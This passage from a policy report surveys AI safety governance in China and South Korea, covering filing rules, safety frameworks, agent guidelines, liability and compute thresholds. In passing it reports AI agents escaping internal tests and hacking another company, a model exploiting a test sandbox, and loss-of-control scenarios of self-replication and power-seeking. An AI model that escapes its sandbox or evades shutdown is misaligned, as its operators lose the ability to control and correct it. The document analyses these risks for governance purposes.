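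2. It tests the service. Under Article 4 the service must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risks to check. The TC260 document on which that standard builds asked for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. A second bank held questions that the model should refuse.
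3. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials put their own questions to the model, then pass the file to Beijing.
4. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company may launch. It must then watch for illegal output, stop it, correct the model and report what happened.

This is a real barrier, and a company that skips it can lose its product. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 31 risks fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. None of these categories covers whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or would resist an attempt to shut it down. A chatbot that refuses questions about terrorism may also refuse some dangerous questions about biology, but nobody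 has to measure what it could do if a user got past the refusals. The earlier TC260 document contains a request that providers be careful with AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, but no test to go with it.

The filing requirement also applies too late to cover loss of control during internal testing, because it takes effect only when a laboratory offers a service to the public. A Chinese laboratory whose agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would have had nothing to file.

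### Two versions of the safety framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* addresses the more extreme dangers. It was first published in September 2024, and a longer version followed a year later, both under the CAC's guidance.

| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | AI acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans | A sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence comes first, and AI then gathers resources, replicates itself and seeks power |
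| Governing principle | None specifically on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Safeguards | Emergency controls for AI in government, vital infrastructure and safety-critical fields | Humans keep the final decision at critical stages; "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Sorting of systems | Registration above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or in certain sectors | Five risk levels, based on intelligence, use and scale |
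| Binding on developers | No | No |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control in one sentence, at the end of its section on ethical risks. The countermeasure it proposes fits this risk poorly, because it concerns AI installed in places such as ministries and power grids, whereas an AI that acquires resources for itself could start anywhere. The framework's proposal to register systems above a capability threshold was more promising, because it would have covered powerful models whatever their use. The 2023 measures have no such threshold and apply only to services offered to the public.

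By 2025 the subject had become more prominent. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that human control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China Daily quotes another commentator on the site, a researcher at a Shanghai laboratory, who called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

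A circuit breaker that cuts power to a data centre or revokes an agent's passwords works while the system is still where its operator put it. In the drafters' scenario, the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, so the operator's switch may control only one of many copies. The breaker therefore has to trip early, so someone has to watch for warning signs during training and internal use.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework matters quite a lot even though it is not binding, because they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the second version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks, and standards on labelling AI-generated content that followed from the first version were already in effect. Sheehan and Singer also considered whether the framework was mainly diplomacy,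 since it came with an official English translation, but concluded that its main audience was in China. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have been the natural place to impress a foreign audience.

Sheehan and Singer's argument is persuasive about standards in general but less so about loss of control. Labelling helps the state police what people read and watch, which they identify as the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. The passages on runaway AI have no such history. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that had become cautious about new binding law and was keeping its influence through TC260's technical documents instead. On that account, the framework is partly a substitute for binding rules.

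The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Shikong*, "loss of control", can refer to a machine that malfunctions or to one that escapes human control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. TC260's first framework uses "loss of control" in a passage about faults in self-driving cars and medical software, and discusses AI that seeks power much later. A promise to prevent *shikong* may therefore be about malfunctions such as brake failure.

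China has also begun to plan for AI incidents that it fails to prevent. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. Separate TC260 guidance, finalized in September 2025, sorts incidents in generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity, and suggests what a provider should do before, during and after each. Zhang and colleagues welcome this planning but think it starts too late. They compare it to a fire escape, which limits deaths but, unlike a building code, doesn't prevent fires.

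### The guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists "behavioral loss-of-control" among the dangers of agents' autonomy and wide permissions. It also cites a government target for agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. The guidelines are meant both to limit the dangers and to promote adoption, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 fields in which officials want agents used.

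The Straits Times reported that the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* supports a weaker reading. The passage, which comes under the heading of improving the "toolchain", calls for developing tools that can do these things. It doesn't specify which companies must install them or by when, and it sets no penalty. A developer that ignored it would be out of step with national policy, which is uncomfortable in China, but does not appear to be breaking any rule.

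The part on decisions is more precise. Regulators want to distinguish clearly between decisions only the user may take, those an agent may take once the user has authorised them, and those an agent may take alone. For example, an agent that handles a firm's invoices might sort them by itself and pay them after approval, while only the owner could close the bank account. Even where the agent acts alone, users must keep the right to know what it is doing and to make the final decision.

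This would prevent many ordinary accidents. It would do less against graver dangers, partly because an agent can take thousands of steps in the time a person needs to read about one, and a busy user soon approves everything. A user who wants to attack a hospital will also authorise the attack. Another item in the guidelines does call for better interception of automated attacks and other crimes, again as a capability to build up.

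The guidelines come closest to binding duties in sensitive sectors, where the CAC and the relevant ministry are to decide where agents may operate and can require filings, tests and product recalls. Agents for office work and entertainment fall into a lighter tier of self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. The tier depends on where people use an agent and what harm it could do there. That makes sense for a medical assistant, but an office agent that writes code and has internet access would start in the lighter tier, even though it may be the one best able to break into other systems.

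Some of this reflects a real disagreement about the danger. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict what it can access, and switch it off. Any company that runs agents should take these precautions, but the OpenAI agents were under restrictions too, and they got out. Such limits are software, and frontier models have become very good at finding flaws in software.

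In July TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The guidelines, too, are addressed more to these organisations than to the laboratories that train the underlying models.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

China's courts can impose costs on AI developers without a new law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued a 24-article opinion telling judges how to handle disputes over AI. In *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which includes the opinion's text, the court acknowledges that China has no dedicated AI law and says it drew on existing laws, such as the Civil Code.

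Unless a statute provides otherwise, a victim must show that the developer, provider or user was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how far its risks extended, what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

Physical AI products come under stricter rules. *规则转译* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Sun Haoliang in Legal Daily, explains that self-driving cars and other AI systems with a physical body fall under product liability. Chinese law then holds the producer responsible for a defect even if the producer was not at fault. To decide whether a product was defective, a judge looks at its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Generative AI is treated differently because it mainly produces information and doesn't injure anyone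 directly.

An agent that exists only as software would presumably fall under the fault rule, even though it can cause physical damage. A worker's family can rely on product liability if a warehouse robot crushes the worker, but if a software agent shuts down the warehouse's ventilation, they may have to prove that somebody was careless, using records that the developer holds.

The opinion may still give the voluntary frameworks some force. A judge who asks what precautions were technically possible could see that TC260's list includes circuit breakers and ask why the developer had none. No Chinese court is known to have reasoned this way about a runaway agent, and a court could do so only after an accident, if someone survived to sue. Liability is also a weak tool against a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

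The court was more lenient toward open-source developers. It told judges to distinguish between open and closed models when they divide responsibility, and it offered an exemption in the part on intellectual property. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that someone who provides free, open-source code modules and has publicly described their functions and safety risks may avoid liability. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended the exemption in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that a provider who gives the work away can't control what others later build with it.

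Shen has a point about fairness, but the exemption gives a developer little reason to hold back a dangerous open-weight model. It isn't clear that "code modules" include a model's weights, or that judges would extend the exemption beyond intellectual property. If they did, a developer could publish a hazardous model with an honest warning and owe nothing to the people it harms.

### Promised laws and export controls

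The government keeps saying that broader legislation is coming. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI bill in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but didn't produce one. In its 2026 plan, it called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In August, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that research into such legislation was speeding up. The current five-year plan, which the Supreme People's Court cites, also calls for better AI laws and for work on rules that divide responsibility among developers, operators and users. A new law would close the biggest gap if it covered training and internal use, which the filing system doesn't cover.

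Export controls could help prevent some misuse of AI abroad. TC260's first framework says that anyone supplying models and algorithms to other countries should comply with export controls, though it creates none itself. It also calls for better ways to trace where AI systems end up, so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction.

If Chinese officials assessed how a model could be misused before allowing its export, China would have a test for dangerous capabilities, which its domestic filing system lacks. The test would not affect open-weight models that are already public.

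### How far the duties fall short of the warnings

The 2025 framework warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it advises developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. As with loss of control, the advice is not binding. The filing process does not require developers to find out how much their models have learned about these weapons.

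We can infer less from the absence of a written duty in China than in Britain, because Chinese authorities have many ways to pressure a company. This year, according to PolicyCN, they blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. If a laboratory's agents attacked a Chinese bank, the state would surely contact the laboratory within hours. But officials apply this kind of pressure after they notice a problem. Without a duty to test for dangerous abilities and report the results, they depend on what companies choose to tell them, much as AISI does.

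Zhang and colleagues propose to close the gap using China's existing regulatory system. Regulators would require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer keep a safety policy stating in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. This seems the most practical reform proposed, since the CAC can already hold back a launch, a power Britain has found hard to obtain. Testing would be the difficult part. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's, and officials used to checking a chatbot's political content would need different skills to test whether it can build a virus. The tests would also have to begin before a filing is due, or they would miss a model that escapes during development.

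Open-weight models would remain the hardest case. The 2025 framework was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss their risks, including criminals using them to train "malicious models". It recommended that developers and others strengthen their assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, a response Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also envisage outside bodies and security researchers auditing open models. Publishing a model makes such audits easier, but by the time they begin, the model can no longer be recalled.

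Under the filing rules, a company that builds a public chatbot in China on another developer's open-weight model must file it, which includes testing its answers. Someone who runs the same model privately doesn't have to file, nor does a company that offers it only to users abroad. Much of the demand for Chinese open-weight models is foreign, so many users have only the safeguards the developer chose to build in, which can be removed.

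## Who takes part in China's debate about AI risk?

Most Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have no legal force, so how much they matter depends on who issued them and who repeats them. President Xi Jinping, Communist Party journals, ministries, state-backed institutes, scientists and companies have all addressed the subject.

Chinese readers can follow the American debate too. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a long article on the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), described an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that no laboratory knew how to monitor advanced AI reliably or make it act as intended. On the same day, 10 September, the Global Times, a Party newspaper, relayed three Anthropic researchers' warnings of human extinction, according to Cowhig's translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). The subject is clearly not taboo, but there are limits on discussing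 who is to blame and what China should do.

### How to judge the authority of a text

Nobody has published rules about who may argue what, but the texts of 2024 to 2026 suggest roughly this pattern:

| Channel | What people can argue there | What is usually missing | How far it commits the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | AI must stay under human control | Tests, deadlines, names of companies | Sets a direction for ministries and companies |
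| Party journals | Bolder claims, including a threat to human survival | Criticism of the leadership | Little, until leaders or ministries take up the claim |
| Ministries | Dangers in the ministry's own field, and the need for new laws | Doubts about developing AI | Shows what the ministry wants to do |
| State-backed institutes | Test results, thresholds, foreign practice | Power to enforce anything | Not at all, though regulators may borrow the work |
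| Scientists | Slowing down work on superintelligence | Direct attacks on Chinese policy | Not at all |
| Companies | General promises, research on unreliable agents | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Not at all |
| Drafts for comment | Wording, technical limits, exemptions | Disagreement with the policy's aims | Not until the final version |

Outsiders can judge whether a statement reflects policy partly by the speaker's rank and where it appears. An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, generally carries more weight than a commentary on the journal's website. A more useful test is whether officials repeat a phrase and then act on it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leadership, in April 2025 that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Five months later TC260 finalized its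 guidance on AI emergencies, which it had published as a draft the previous December. Xi used nearly the same words in a speech in July 2026, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website repeated them a week later, and in September the state security minister asked for a platform to do the monitoring. When officials have repeated a phrase and acted on it in this way, an outsider can be fairly confident that it is policy.

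Companies also pay attention to the signals. Samm Sacks, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, heard officials and academics in Shanghai use careful language that companies would interpret and might benefit from following. Company staff can also ask for changes to the law, within limits. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba that praised China's rules as friendly to innovation but called for a single AI law to make them clearer.

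### What officials said in 2026

Xi Jinping made the year's most authoritative statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He said that AI must always be under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's forum that this was the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically in relation to AI. At a Politburo session in January, he had raised the danger in relation to future technologies in general.

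Arcesati is cautious about what Xi meant. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before the speech seemed to include preserving human judgement and power, which is a wider concern than an AI that escapes. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is a better clue to his meaning, because "inherent" may refer to flaws in the models themselves. But he named no test that a model must pass. Much of the speech was about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries, and he urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that fits American technology controls.

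A week later, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary signed Zhong Yan on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that humans lose control completely and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, but leaned towards Hinton. Zhong blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market, and ruled out refusing to develop the technology.

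Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six risks in an essay of 13 September. It appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Chinese text lists them as follows:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use AI to spread rumours and fake videos cheaply and on a large scale.
2. **Cyber-attacks.** American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make hacking faster and easier.
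3. **Espionage.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign products.
4. **Monopoly.** Some countries use export restrictions and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can worsen prejudice, and nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions.
6. **War.** The side with better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield.

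The list does not include loss of control. Chen came closest in a passage about agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, but there he warned that an outsider might take over the user's device. One would expect that focus from a minister whose job is to catch spies and protect the Party. Chen justified the essay as a way of carrying out Xi's instructions, according to Cowhig's translation of the opening. He called for faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. If the legislature took that literally, the law would cover the training and internal testing that China's filing rules leave out.

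*Qiushi* went much further in mid-November, publishing an essay that described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims differ from what people intended, and that humanity might not survive it. In Matt Sheehan's view, no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" as a looser "intelligence burst". Neither Xi's July speech nor Chen's six risks included a similar warning, though the essay did not call for a slowdown.

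### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September, Beijing warned about AI and, at almost the same time, dismissed American calls to slow it down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Beijing called some of the American warnings "fearmongering" and saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The Straits Times reported that the Global Times, which had just relayed the Anthropic researchers' fears, attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

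The Cold War reading has some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to coordinate among themselves before they approach authoritarian states. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to preserve an American lead. The Chinese replies mostly address the motive behind the plan, but a plan can serve American interests and still be based on a correct assessment of the danger.

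Chinese industry has another argument for continuing to develop AI. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". His doubt about how advanced Chinese AI is may be out of date. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, during cybersecurity testing. The finding came from US-based Frontier Security, and the Straits Times describes the sandbox as belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute.

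### Scientists and institutes

Scientists can argue in state media for slower AI development. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a research institute with no power to regulate. In an interview with 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily, he said that the current method of teaching models human values through human feedback might well fail with superintelligence. He wanted an international body with real executive power, and thought it better to slow down slightly than to rush humanity into irreversible danger.

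Zeng's argument was politically safe. He said countries with advanced technology had a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly, and he praised China's own plan for global governance. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. It appeared in February, seven months before Beijing dismissed a similar idea from American companies, so Beijing's objection was at least partly to who had proposed it.

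Zeng also connects Chinese institutions with foreign researchers. With Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, he led a November report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based international organisation. Contributors to the report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, state research institutes, and foreign groups such as SaferAI. The report assesses 24 countries' readiness and treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing problems. It says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. Even so, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. A note states that the report does not represent any country's position,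 which probably makes it easier for so many institutions to take part.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute. Unlike Britain's AISI, it is a network of existing institutions. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to, and in July 2025 it convened the meeting where Chinese companies updated their safety promises.

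The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together outside government. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started them in October 2023. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the fifth meeting, held in London in April. Participants signed a statement warning that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could acquire some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. In an earlier statement, from September 2024, participants asked governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, signed that statement, so the ideas can reach policymakers through at least one signatory.

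Misuse by terrorists and criminals is an easier topic for such meetings than a slowdown, because neither government has to give up anything in the race. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, published a report on such misuse in March after discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue.

Other academics are more speculative. A July 2026 Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues has the "superintelligence era" in its title and lists an expert from a state standards institute among its advisers. *A Grand Global Collaboration*, an article by David Daokui Li and Wu in an international journal, argues that humanity should treat AI as an emerging civilization with which it must coexist. Li is an economist and former member of China's Monetary Policy Committee. Such views show how wide the academic debate is, but nothing suggests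 that they guide policy.

The most practical expert proposal is the voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a developer estimates a model's abilities before training it, tests them before release and keeps monitoring afterwards. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protection and more oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The framework also has thresholds for hacking and loss of control, so it covers much of what the CAC's 31 risks omit. Its suggested biology tests rely on sets of questions, which measure what a model knows better than whether a novice could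 use that knowledge in a laboratory.

### What companies promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, including by attacking their own safeguards. The 2025 update added a promise to examine misuse of AI in "frontier fields" more closely, and five more companies signed. Under the commitments, each company decides which abilities are dangerous and what result would stop a release.

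Zhang and colleagues found that companies had published little to show how they keep these promises. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had also signed the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which require signatories to publish a safety framework, but none had done so. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek had reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyber-attacks, but did not disclose the results.

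Companies outside China share this failing. Eight of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul had not published a framework, and companies can change the frameworks they do publish. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. But outsiders could notice and criticise that change because Anthropic's policy was public, whereas they couldn't if DeepSeek changed a test it hadn't published.

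State researchers fill a little of the gap. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk, partly because people without expertise could often get complete attack code from them. So Chinese institutions can test for dangerous abilities and publish what they find, even about leading domestic companies.

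Developers are also becoming more open about the underlying problems. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Company leaders talk freely about recursive self-improvement too, though often as an engineering goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea "very plain". In jacquesthibs's impression, Chinese companies now expect AI to match people across most tasks but do not expect superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement as a cheaper way to build a product, whereas Amodei sees it as a reason to slow down.

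### Concern or diplomacy?

China has self-interested reasons to fear runaway AI. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* draws on Chen's essay to argue that both Beijing and Washington have reasons to want stronger governance. The Communist Party insists on political control, so it is unlikely to welcome AI that nobody controls. Some Chinese texts on AI risk, such as Zhong's commentary, were written mainly for Chinese readers, and Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo session before he mentioned it to foreign guests.

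Good evidence also supports the diplomatic reading. Xi made his July speech to an international audience, alongside offers of training and technology to developing countries. In September China released a third version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about a possible loss of human control. Thorbecke thinks the English edition was clearly aimed at Western readers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that China has more to gain from sharing foreign concerns now that its models are close to the frontier and it wants to sell them abroad. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

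The same speech can serve both motives. What the government is willing to give up is better evidence of how serious it is. When OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They wanted rapid adoption but accepted less of it because they feared leaks. They have not yet made a comparable sacrifice to address loss of control, for example by making developers prove before release that a model can't evade its operators.

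The concern therefore looks real but secondary to political security, cyber-attacks and growth. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, similarly says that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. That could change quickly, because companies and regulators watch the leadership closely. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish. Either would delay Chinese companies and lose them customers, and would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than another speech.

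## What do South Korea and Japan require of frontier developers?

South Korea's *AI Basic Act*, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of the most heavily trained AI models. Neither Britain nor China has such a law. But the act's fines are capped at about $20,000, the government has put them on hold, and officials said at the start that no existing model met the conditions for these duties. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that calls for companies to cooperate but sets no fines.

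### Which models the Korean law covers

The Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, regulate AI on three tracks, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Companies must disclose their use of generative AI, for instance by labelling its output. Operators of "high-impact" AI have wider duties because they use it in sensitive fields, such as hiring and lending, where it could harm people's safety or rights. Developers of frontier models, which the decree calls "high-performance" AI, have safety duties. A small model can be high-impact if it screens loan applications, and a very large one can be high-performance regardless of its use. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that some systems could be both and face two sets of requirements.

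The threshold for high-performance AI is a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual calculations, over the whole of training. Some English summaries, including the Stimson Center's, mistakenly give it as operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed. The science ministry, which enforces the Act, followed American precedent in choosing the figure.

Under a draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a model that passes the threshold must also meet risk-based criteria to be covered. According to the ministry, the system must use the most advanced technology of its time and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

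The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life cycle, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The draft notice also set deadlines for reporting. A company with a new model might check whether the model helps hackers, add safeguards, watch for misuse after release and report all this to the ministry. The company chooses its own tests and doesn't need the ministry's approval to release the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

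The Act may also fail to reach models that a company uses only internally. According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, the law defines an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides AI". OpenAI should count as a developer because it already provides models in Korea, but it is less clear whether the safety duties apply to a model it has not released. The words "life cycle" suggest that they do, since training is part of that cycle. Even if they do, officials in Seoul would struggle to find out about an unreleased model in California.

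### Would LG or xAI have to comply?

Developers often estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two when the model processes the token and about four when the training program corrects the model.

LG trained EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, on about 14 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion × 14 trillion), about one thirty-seventh of the threshold, so the safety duties do not apply. LG has since built K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, so its size alone does not bring it near the threshold.

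Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in the same month, is a harder case. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. xAI is American, but the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and Koreans can use Grok. Whether the duties apply to xAI then depends on how the ministry judges the model's technology and risks.

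In January, officials said that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. If the estimate for Grok 4 is even roughly right, they must have relied on the other criteria or on the lack of a confirmed figure from the company. That judgement looked defensible then, but it is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. A ministry that wanted to use the law could probably apply it to several models.

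The compute threshold has critics on both sides of the debate over regulation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls the threshold a blunt instrument and argues that officials should look at how systems perform instead. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, thinks the law covers too little and that neither the high-impact category nor the compute threshold can deal with models whose abilities are so general and hard to predict. Both criticisms have merit because compute, although easy to define in advance, is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

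### Fines, the grace period and foreign companies

The ministry first orders a developer that breaks the rules to correct the violation. According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the ministry can fine a developer that ignores the order up to 30 million won (about $20,300), and there are no criminal penalties. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so it would not deter developers by itself. A public order might deter a company, especially one that hoped to sell to the Korean government.

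The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials might extend this grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they are big enough. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* gives the thresholds from the draft decree:

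- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million);
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million);
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months.

Meeting any one of these three thresholds is enough. The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf, including on the safety results that a covered developer must submit. This gives the ministry somebody in the country to whom it can address an order, which partly solves a problem that Britain also faces. The requirement would not cover a small foreign laboratory that publishes an open-weight model and sells nothing, since the laboratory could fall below all three thresholds even if thousands of Koreans ran its model on their own computers.

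American companies took the law seriously, though perhaps because of its rules for ordinary products rather than its frontier duties. CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, opened its comments on the draft decree with concerns about transparency, the definition of high-impact AI and the assessments of its impact. The US government's International Trade Administration advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching in Korea.

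### Six people to evaluate the models

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It studies risks, develops tests and helps companies, but it has no power to punish a developer or stop a release. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes an October visit by reporters, who found the institute building a national system for evaluating AI.

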